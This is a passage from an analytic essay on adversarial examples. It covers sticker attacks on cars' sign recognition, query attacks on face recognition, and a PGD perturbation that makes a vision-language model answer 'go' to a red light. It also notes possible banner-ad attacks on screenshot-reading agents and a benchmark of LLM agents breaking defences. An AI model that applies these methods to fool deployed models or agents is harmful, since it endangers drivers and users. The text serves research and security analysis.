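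The network labelled five of six unaltered printed pictures correctly. With every change limited to 4/255, ordinary PGD reduced this to three, and the new attack reduced it to none. At 2/255, the network still labelled two pictures correctly under the new attack. Xu and colleagues describe these changes as imperceptible, and they are well below the 8/255 at which most of Redgrave and Czajka's forewarned viewers noticed something.

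This experiment shows that a small perturbation can work when printed on paper, but it used only six pictures, one printer and one phone. The attacker also needed the network's gradients and had to photograph each new version with the same kind of camera the system used. Xu and colleagues tested their barely visible patches for street scenes only in a driving simulator, where the patches cut a detector's average precision from 43% to 4%.

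### Attacking a model through its answers

Companies rarely publish the models in their products, so an attacker can develop the attack on a substitute, either trained on the product's answers or downloaded, and rely on the attack transferring to the product. Kurakin and colleagues used transfer to fool a phone app with printed pictures they had made using a different model. An attacker can improve the odds by looking for a perturbation that fools several substitutes at once. Brown and colleagues designed a patch using four networks and tested it on a fifth.

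The other way is to query the product repeatedly. If it returns confidence scores, the attacker can change one pixel value slightly and estimate one entry of the gradient from the change in the score. Doing this for every value of a 224 by 224 colour photograph would take more than 150,000 queries for a single step. Practical attacks therefore change many pixels at once and keep the changes that help.

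Sharif's team also attacked Face++, a commercial face-recognition service that returned only its three best guesses and their scores. Their program started with 25 randomly coloured pairs of glasses and repeatedly moved each one towards the best designs found so far. If the target person was not among the three guesses, it first aimed for someone who was. All four attempted impersonations succeeded after an average of 25 to 134 queries, well within the service's free allowance of 50,000 a month. But the researchers had set up the service to recognise only ten people, and they added the glasses digitally.

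*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, by Justin Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues, includes a test on the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, one of the most robust of its time. Drawing a line across a digit at a random angle fooled the network after a median of six queries. The line was obvious, but the digit was still readable. A line changes a few pixels by a large amount, whereas the network had learned to resist small changes to every pixel.

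### Thirty tests on four cars

Two kinds of evidence suggested that such attacks might also work on products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving, though a result from one car is weak evidence about others. Published attacks on road signs also often transferred between research models.

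*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers drove each car past a sign at 5 miles per hour in an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Depending on the car, they used a stop sign, a 25 mph speed limit sign or both, for a total of five combinations of car and sign.

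Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with their advice. They computed each attack on two public detectors as substitutes. This gave six sets of stickers for each of the five combinations, or 30 tests, and they ran each test three times.

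The car recognised the sign every time in 28 of the 30 tests and missed it every time in the other two. The attacks' overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car. One used the attack of Eykholt and colleagues, which had the lowest published transfer rate of the three (18.9%). The attack with the highest published rate (89.8%) failed in all ten of its tests, although its designers had reported fooling a commercial car. Published transfer rates were a poor predictor of which attack would work on a given car.

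Wang and colleagues suggest that one reason is the cars' memory for signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reported the sign. Stickers meant to hide a sign from such a car therefore have to work at every moment when the camera could recognise it, while an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign has to work only once.

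Suppose an attack succeeds with probability f in each of m periods, and each period is long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If the periods are independent, the chances of success are

- hiding a sign: fᵐ
- making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and a false sign appears about 97% of the time. Averaging over the video frames would give 50% for both. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to measurements on research models. The success rate of the attack by Eykholt and colleagues fell from an average of 56.8% to 6.6%, even when the attacker had full access to the model. These estimates are probably too low because they assume independence, and stickers that fool a camera at one moment are likely to fool it at the next.

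Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop sign had it. The simplest additional explanation is that the stickers often failed to transfer to the cars' models, but nobody outside the companies can check this directly.

Hiding a sign might work more often at normal speeds than at the 5 miles per hour used in the tests. A car takes over 20 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, compared with less than four seconds at 30, and by Wang and colleagues' formula, the extra time gives it more chances to memorise the sign. They did not try to make the four cars detect false signs, which the formula predicts would be easier than hiding real ones. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every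 car from each brand, although they tested at most one model per brand.

### A red light that means "go"

Newer systems often use a vision-language model, which takes a picture with a written question and produces a written answer. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* shows that the old attack also works on these models. The target was PaliGemma 2, a small model from Google that anyone can download. Given a photograph of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?", the model output "stop".

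A language model computes a logit for every word or part of a word that could come next, so an attacker can treat it as a classifier with a very large number of labels. NVIDIA used PGD to change only the picture, raising the logit of "go" relative to that of "stop". Carlini and Wagner used the same gap between logits in 2016, but NVIDIA left out their rule for stopping once the target is ahead. After four steps, "stop" still led by 1.3. After eight, "go" led by 4.2, and after twenty it led by 8.1, which made it more than 3,000 times as probable as "stop".

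NVIDIA then used the same method to make the model answer "eject", which was unrelated to the question. An ordinary traffic-light classifier could at worst choose the wrong label from a small set, but software that acts on a language model's answer has to handle answers its designers never considered.

The demonstration used one picture and one small model, with full access to its weights, so it does not show how easily an outsider could fool a leading commercial model. NVIDIA also made a version confined to a white square, like a sticker, but found it too sensitive to position, light and camera noise to be likely to work when printed. Attacks may be easier on screens than on streets. Some AI agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots, and NVIDIA points out that an attacker might control part of the screen through a banner advertisement. The attacker would not have to deal with printers,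 weather or viewing angles, but would still need to predict where the advertisement will appear and find an attack that works on the agent's model.

### What attackers do instead

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that someone would have reason to attack with a change nobody could notice, but found no convincing example. Often an attacker would benefit from being subtle, for instance to avoid blame or to use the same trick for longer, but could still succeed with a visible change.

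Stop signs were researchers' favourite example. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because some blow over in the wind. They make similar objections to other popular examples. A driver avoiding traffic cameras can cover the number plate with fake mud, and an impostor at a guarded door needs a disguise that fools the guard as well as the camera.

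An attacker could even submit unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Defences can make this easier. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, for example, got more than twice as many unaltered pictures wrong as an ordinary network. Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagreed with the others about how much such errors matter. He thought their number mattered less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. Computed perturbations generally produce errors of this kind.

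Gilmer and colleagues also describe attacks that were already common. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters. Their viewers accept the obvious changes because they also want the filter to fail. Image spam and malware are other examples. All of these attackers have a reason to fool an automated system, and none has to stay close to a picture chosen by someone else.

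Research on evasion comes closest to crime when it deals with malware. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) reports that researchers have repeatedly got altered malware past machine-learning detectors. It also mentions that researchers at the Chinese company Tencent made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes by putting a few stickers on the road.

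The research organisation MITRE collects attacks on AI systems in a public catalogue called ATLAS, but not every entry describes a crime. Schröer and colleagues cite one case in which researchers got malware past a detector made by the security company Kaspersky, although they could see only its outputs. The paper calls them both "researchers" and "attackers", so a reader could easily mistake the demonstration for a criminal attack. Most of the actual misuse it reports involves attackers using AI rather than attacking it. State-backed hacking groups used chatbots to gather information on targets, and fraudsters cloned familiar voices.

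Security professionals have not treated attacks on cameras as urgent. Xu and colleagues report that Black Hat, a major security conference, has been reluctant to accept talks on these attacks, on the grounds that "industry hasn't cared much because it doesn't impact most of them".

However, a lack of known crimes would not prove there is no danger. There may have been few targets worth attacking, or victims may not have recognised the attacks. If a sticker makes a car miss a stop sign, the failure looks like an ordinary mistake. A company may never learn about malware that its detector let through.

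The argument that attackers have few targets is weaker than it was. Wang and colleagues found evidence of sign-reading cameras in cars from at least 13 of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. But an attacker gains little if the only effect is that a sign doesn't appear on the driver's display. It is harder to rule out that attacks are going undetected, which may be happening in any field.

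Spam and video piracy offer some evidence about real attackers, because attackers there have plenty of targets and defenders can see many of the attempts. Gilmer and colleagues describe simple, visible methods in both, which suggests that attackers avoid computed perturbations mainly because they don't need them. Attackers might start using perturbations if filters began to stop the simpler methods, or if someone else did the computing. Brown and colleagues warned in 2017 that one person could design a patch and share it online for anyone to print.

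## 2018 to 2026: Why writing on offensive AI cites this result

AI was only the target in Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attacks, but reports about AI as a weapon also cover adversarial examples, for two reasons. Some writers use "malicious use of AI" or "offensive AI" for any attack that involves AI, whether AI is the tool or the target. Writers also draw conclusions from adversarial examples about what attackers will be able to do. The wide definition does little harm if readers know about it, but some of the conclusions are much better supported than others.

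### Five properties of a tool and one of a target

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) forecast how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI over the following five years. It covered any case in which someone "deploys AI technology or compromises an AI system" to harm the security of others, a scope that deliberately included attacks on AI systems.

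Brundage and colleagues start from six properties of AI. Five make it useful to an attacker: it can serve good and bad ends alike, it does tasks cheaply and at scale, it can outperform people, it lets its user stay anonymous and far from the victim, and new methods spread quickly because they are software. The sixth is that AI systems have unresolved vulnerabilities, including adversarial examples and poisoned training data, which make them attractive targets. Brundage and colleagues therefore predict that attacks on AI systems will become more common as AI spreads.

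Brundage and colleagues write that changing a few pixels in an image of a stop sign could make a self-driving car's AI misread it, although people would still see a stop sign. This example conflates editing an image with altering a physical sign. Someone at the roadside can put stickers on the sign but cannot edit the car's camera image, and stickers have worked much less reliably on commercial cars than on research models. Brundage and colleagues also warn that one attack could make many robots fail at once if they all run the same model. Their worst case, an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons, could be an ordinary break-in that uses no adversarial example.

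In most of Brundage and colleagues' other scenarios, the attacker uses AI, for example for personalised phishing, swarms of armed drones or fake videos of politicians. In a few of the experiments they describe, both the attack and the defence use AI. Co-author Hyrum Anderson had worked with colleagues on a program that learned by trial and error how to alter malicious files until they got past a malware detector. The paper suggests that criminals could train such a program with VirusTotal, a public service that runs any uploaded file through more than 60 security tools and shows the results. But all these experiments were done by security researchers, and in early 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented case of criminals using AI in an attack.

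They cite only the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues when they describe adversarial examples as an unresolved vulnerability. Their reference list does not include *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. A marginal note cites "Carlini et al., 2016" for adversarial examples, which a reader could easily mistake for that paper. The citation actually refers to *Hidden Voice Commands*, a paper about attacks on voice assistants.

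The report cites Szegedy and colleagues for the claim that the vulnerability is "unresolved", but Carlini and Wagner's paper would have supported that word better. Szegedy and colleagues showed that the vulnerability existed, which cannot show that it is still unresolved years later. The evidence for that is the record of failed defences. An early and prominent case was defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner defeated.

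### When "AI attack" means an attack on AI

In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Comiter (2019) uses the term "AI attack" for any deliberate manipulation of an AI system that makes it malfunction. AI is always the target, even in the chapter on "offensive weaponization", though someone who saw "AI attack" on its own would probably take it to mean an attack carried out by AI.

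The paper opens with a terrorist who needs only $1.50 worth of tape to make self-driving cars detect a green light instead of a stop sign. Its source for the tape is an experiment by Eykholt and colleagues, in which stickers made research classifiers classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The experiment does not show that a few pieces of tape would make a working car detect a green light.

Comiter cites Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper for image changes that people cannot see. The chapters that explain the attacks cite only one paper by Carlini and Wagner, from 2018, about fooling speech recognition. Both policy reports therefore rely on the existence of adversarial examples, but neither uses the 2016 finding that a leading defence failed against better attacks.

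The proposal about weapons is that the United States should develop ways to fool the military AI of its rivals, much as armies jam enemy radar. Comiter expects this to turn a growing strength of countries such as China into a weakness, and to teach the US military how to protect its own systems. The obvious danger is that the weapon leaks. EternalBlue, a method of breaking into computers that the US National Security Agency had kept secret, later played a part in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. Comiter argues that attacks on AI can be different:

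1. The maker of ordinary software can patch a flaw once someone reports it. A government that finds a flaw therefore has to choose between reporting it and exploiting it.
2. Nobody can patch the weakness behind attacks on AI, and everyone already knows about it.
3. Keeping quiet therefore leaves nobody worse protected. If a rival could exploit the weakness anyway, building the weapon adds little danger.

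Comiter accepts that the usual worry about leaks returns if the rival could not have devised the attack alone. But the second step also confuses the general weakness with a particular attack. Although it is well known that classifiers can be fooled, only the attacker knows which pattern fools a given system. A defender who learns the pattern can retrain or replace that system, as Comiter advises the military to do after an attack. Comiter also expects attackers to use their best patterns rarely, to keep the other side from discovering them. If secrecy is that valuable to the attacker, disclosure must have some value to the defender, so whoever finds a pattern still has to choose between reporting it and exploiting it.

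Comiter also points out that attacks on AI can protect people. China uses face recognition to track Uighur Muslims in Xinjiang, and glasses that confuse such systems could help someone avoid surveillance. A kidnapper could wear the same glasses to hide from the police. Publishing a defence against them would help both the police and the Chinese government, so Comiter thinks governments may sometimes have reason to keep a defence secret, whereas the argument over ordinary software flaws is usually about whether to keep the flaw secret.

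### What security experts worried about

*The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues, 2023) defines offensive AI more broadly than most of the work discussed so far, including both attacks using AI and attacks against AI. The second kind includes using "knowledge of AI" to exploit a defender's AI products, even if the attacker runs no AI. Carlini and Wagner's attacks count as offensive AI under this definition.

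Mirsky and colleagues started with ATT&CK, MITRE's table of the steps attackers take against organisations, from gathering information to the final damage. Five academic groups divided up the steps and searched the literature for ways AI could help with each. They found 33 capabilities in seven groups: automation, keeping a campaign going, stealing credentials, developing exploits, gathering information, manipulating people, and stealth. They then asked experts from universities, industry and government to assess the threats. Respondents came from organisations including MITRE, IBM, Microsoft, Airbus and Huawei.

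Based on the answers, 24 of the 33 capabilities fell in the class of significant threats. The most threatening groups were developing exploits, manipulating people and gathering information, in that order. Evading an intrusion detection system, which watches a network for signs of a break-in, ranked last of the 24. It is the listed capability most like the attacks on image classifiers, because the attacker alters an input so that a model labels something malicious as harmless.

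Mirsky and colleagues suggest that the low rank reflects attackers' lack of access to the detector's training data. That can only be part of the reason, and a lack of feedback could matter more. In their PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues did almost as well with a substitute model as with the detector itself, but they could see the detector's labels. An attacker outside a company's network usually can't see what its detector flagged, and may learn that an attempt failed only when the company cuts off access.

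Experts in universities and industry mostly disagreed about the top threats. Academics worried most about biometric spoofing, such as fooling fingerprint readers or face recognition. Industry experts worried most that attackers would use AI to work out how a product functions, known as reverse engineering, which could expose a company's trade secrets. Both groups ranked impersonation, such as a fake video call from a manager, second. Impersonation came first when Mirsky and colleagues combined the answers, because neither group's first choice ranked as highly with the other.

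Biometric spoofing can also be a form of evasion, so the academics ranked one kind of attack on AI first, although another kind came last among the significant threats overall. The difference may be because a person at a face scanner controls what the camera sees and learns at once whether the attempt worked, or because academics had read more papers about glasses that fool face recognition. The survey measured opinions, and the experts gave them before language models could do long software tasks on their own, so the ranking is a poor guide to the threats of 2026.

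### Two subjects or one?

Schröer and colleagues distinguish adversarial AI from offensive AI. By their definitions, the attacks of 2016 are adversarial AI but not offensive AI, because the attacker needs only an ordinary optimiser, not a system that has learned something. Developers also use this optimiser, Adam, to train neural networks, but Adam itself only adjusts a list of numbers to make another number smaller, as do related methods that engineers use to design aircraft wings.

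There is a good case for the wider definition, because a company's security team has to deal with both kinds of attack. A criminal may even use both in the same break-in, for instance by writing a convincing email with a language model and disguising the attached malware so that an AI-based filter misses it. Mirsky and colleagues were writing about threats to organisations, so leaving out either kind would have made their list less useful to readers.

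For laws and technical defences, though, the distinction is useful. A bank can reduce the danger from cloned voices by calling customers back on a known number, and making an image classifier more robust would reduce its errors, but neither defence would help with the other problem. Brundage and colleagues ask whether the law should punish adversarial examples in the same way as hacking. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign has not broken into any computer, so a hacking law might not apply. A law against using AI to commit crimes might not apply either, since that person may have used no AI.

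The wide definition is misleading when writers use evidence about one kind of attack as evidence about the other. "Researchers have repeatedly demonstrated offensive AI" is true under Mirsky and colleagues' definition even if every demonstration is an attack on an image classifier. A reader who takes "offensive AI" to mean AI that attacks would wrongly conclude that the demonstrations showed AI carrying out attacks.

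### Does deploying AI create new targets?

Brundage and colleagues concluded in 2018 that if a model makes decisions that matter to someone, and that person can influence its input, then that person has a reason to cause errors. This conclusion requires few further assumptions.

Comiter gives the example of a military that trains a classifier to recognise enemy aircraft from their radar signatures and keeps its data and model perfectly secure. The enemy can still measure its own aircraft, build a similar collection of signatures and train a substitute model. It can then look for alterations to the aircraft that fool the substitute, and hope they also fool the original. Because the enemy controls the aircraft, it can make these alterations. It is unclear whether they would work in real radar conditions, and the experience with road signs suggests caution.

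Several organisations may also depend on the same model. Comiter calls such a shared model a monoculture, and compares the risk to Western fears that the Chinese company Huawei could become the only supplier of telecommunications network equipment. A specialist supplier can afford better protection than each customer could alone, but an attack that works on the supplier's model works against every customer at once. Attacks can also transfer between separately trained models, so even companies with their own models are not fully independent of each other.

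Replacing people or older software with AI does not necessarily make a system less secure overall, because what it replaces also has weaknesses. Comiter describes how the Allies used inflatable tanks before the Normandy landings to convince human analysts studying photographs for Germany that the invasion would come at Calais. To show that AI had made things worse, someone would have to compare how often attackers fool the new system with how often they fooled the old one, and how much harm each mistake does.

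Comiter proposes a test for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, based on how much value the system adds, how easy it is to attack, how much damage an attack would do, what would be lost without it, and whether there are alternatives. A filter that removes terrorist propaganda from a social network passes, because an attack would at worst make the filter useless, and people alone could never check billions of images a day. This argument slightly understates the possible harm, since a company that trusts its filter may employ fewer human moderators and be worse off than before if the filter fails. Comiter's advice to keep checking samples by hand would reduce that risk. The same weakness in a self-driving car could kill someone, so the car might not pass the test.

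### Does evasion help an attack get past AI-based defences?

Attackers can also fool malware classifiers by altering the input, but the image results alone do not show this. Almost any small change to a photograph produces another valid photograph, whereas changing a few bytes of a program may stop it from running. An attacker therefore needs changes that fool the classifier and leave the malware working. Biggio and colleagues met this requirement for PDF files by only adding keywords, and Anderson's team later did something similar for Windows programs. Those experiments are the evidence that malware classifiers can be fooled, though the image attacks are a reason to expect that the experiments would work.

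The attacker also needs a way to find the right change. Comiter ranks the possibilities by how much the attacker has access to: the model itself, its training data, its outputs, or none of these, which leaves trial and error. Malware writers can often test their files in private, because anyone can buy commercial antivirus software. They may not be able to do the same with a company's own network monitor, which may not be for sale.

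How much an attacker gains by fooling a classifier depends on the other defences. Suppose a company has three independent defences and each stops 80% of attacks. The probability that an attack gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If one of the three is a classifier that the attacker can always fool, the probability rises to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. That fivefold increase is serious for a company that faces thousands of attempts, but 96% of attacks still fail. If the classifier is the only defence, every attack gets through.

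People most often leave out the premise that attackers need this method at all. So far, simple tricks have often been enough to get past a filter. Comiter expects this to change as tools improve, and compares the situation to deepfakes, the fake videos that amateurs began making once someone had packaged the technique in an app. Software libraries for attacking classifiers already existed in 2019, and Comiter thought that turning one into a one-click program would take a weekend. The comparison is only partly convincing. A deepfake app needs only pictures of the victim, whereas an attack on a classifier has to work on a model that its owner may keep secret and update at any time. An app could package the optimiser, but its users would still need a suitable substitute model or many queries to the target.

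### Does the result show that AI is a capable attacker?

The 2016 attacks do not show that an AI system can be a capable attacker. Carlini and Wagner devised the attacks, wrote the programs and chose the targets, and an ordinary optimiser carried out the calculations. The neural network only misclassified the altered images. The result is evidence that image classifiers are easy to fool, and it would be equally strong evidence of that if no AI could attack anything. Showing that AI can be a capable attacker would require separate evidence that an AI system can do the part Carlini and Wagner did.

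The connection between the two subjects is indirect: defeating the safeguards of an AI model can free that model for misuse.

In 2025, a team that included Nicholas Carlini, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr introduced *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that tests whether a language model can break defences against adversarial examples on its own. AI is therefore both the means and the target of the attack. An optimiser may still compute the perturbations, but the language model has to do the researchers' work of understanding the defence, finding a way to attack it and writing a program that does so. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues had thought this work impossible to automate.

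The benchmark has two kinds of defences. Some are real defences from published research whose code the team could obtain and run. The others resemble homework exercises, with code written so that a student can concentrate on the attack. The best combination of models broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences.

The results for single models show that the exercises are a poor guide to the real task. One agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. Another, built on a stronger model, broke fewer exercises (54%) but more real defences (21%). The team attributes the gap to the difficulty of working with real research code.

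These scores are direct evidence that AI models from early 2025 could attack other AI, but far from reliably. Agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so the scores are best treated as a minimum for what AI can do in 2026. They also provide little evidence about harm, because breaking a published defence on a standard set of images doesn't hurt anyone. The benchmark is useful in practice to researchers, who could have an agent test a new defence before they publish it.

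Most of the concern about AI as an attacker involves ordinary software, where no perturbation is necessary. To find a flaw in a program, an AI agent can read the code, look for a missing check, write an input that should trigger the fault, and run the program to test it. The target program need not contain a neural network, and the input does not have to resemble anything. Brundage and colleagues describe an early example, the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs attacked one another and defended themselves without human help. The winner then did badly against human experts. Language models have since made such systems far more capable, and the experts in Mirsky and colleagues' survey already ranked exploit development as the most threatening group of capabilities.

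This kind of attack would be just as dangerous if image classifiers were perfectly robust. The defender also has a remedy that the owner of a classifier lacks, because a programmer who learns of a missing check can add it. Defenders can use the same agent to search for flaws before the software goes on sale.

### Will attackers keep the advantage?

Comiter argues that attackers of machine-learning systems have an "inherent advantage" because the training data are finite and the possible alterations are infinite. Attackers may have the advantage against today's classifiers, but this argument doesn't establish it, because an infinite number of possible attacks need not include one that works. A certificate from randomised smoothing, for example, rules out infinitely many perturbations at once. Certificates currently cover only small perturbations, so attackers still have many options. They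 have them because today's classifiers are fragile and today's proofs are weak, which research could change.

The better evidence that attackers have an advantage is the long list of defences that looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. But those tests favour the attacker by design, because the defence stays fixed while the attacker studies it, often with full access and as much time as necessary. This is the right way to test a claim of security, but in a real conflict the defender can also limit queries, replace the model or call in a person. Comiter suggests watching for users who submit the same picture to a filter a hundred times, though such a user might be a developer testing a new product. An attacker can also avoid notice by spreading the queries over many accounts.

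Even if attackers had a permanent advantage over image classifiers, we could infer little from it about other kinds of attack. Comiter contrasts ordinary software flaws, which are mistakes that programmers can fix, with the weakness of classifiers, which comes from the way they learn. If the two are that different, the failure to repair classifiers is no reason to expect that defenders will fail to repair software. Anyone who generalises from classifiers to another kind of attack has to show that defenders there also lack a reliable repair, and that the attacks take fewer resources than the defences needed to stop them.

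Brundage and colleagues wrote that they could not settle whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage overall, and they expected the balance to differ between areas. Defenders can also use AI on a large scale. For example, a big email company can protect millions of customers with one good spam filter. Brundage and colleagues also expected academic ambition to produce better defenses against adversarial examples. That has partly happened, since the best image classifiers have become much more robust.

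They were more pessimistic about people, who they thought were much harder to protect from manipulation than computers are from hacking. They also expected drone attacks to outpace defences for a while, because drones are cheap and protecting every public place is expensive. Mirsky and colleagues add that AI helps attackers most in the early stages of an attack, when they can train and test their models without entering the victim's network. They also expect attackers to run many fast campaigns at once and overwhelm the people responding. None of these reasons to worry about attackers using AI depends on whether a small perturbation can fool an image classifier.
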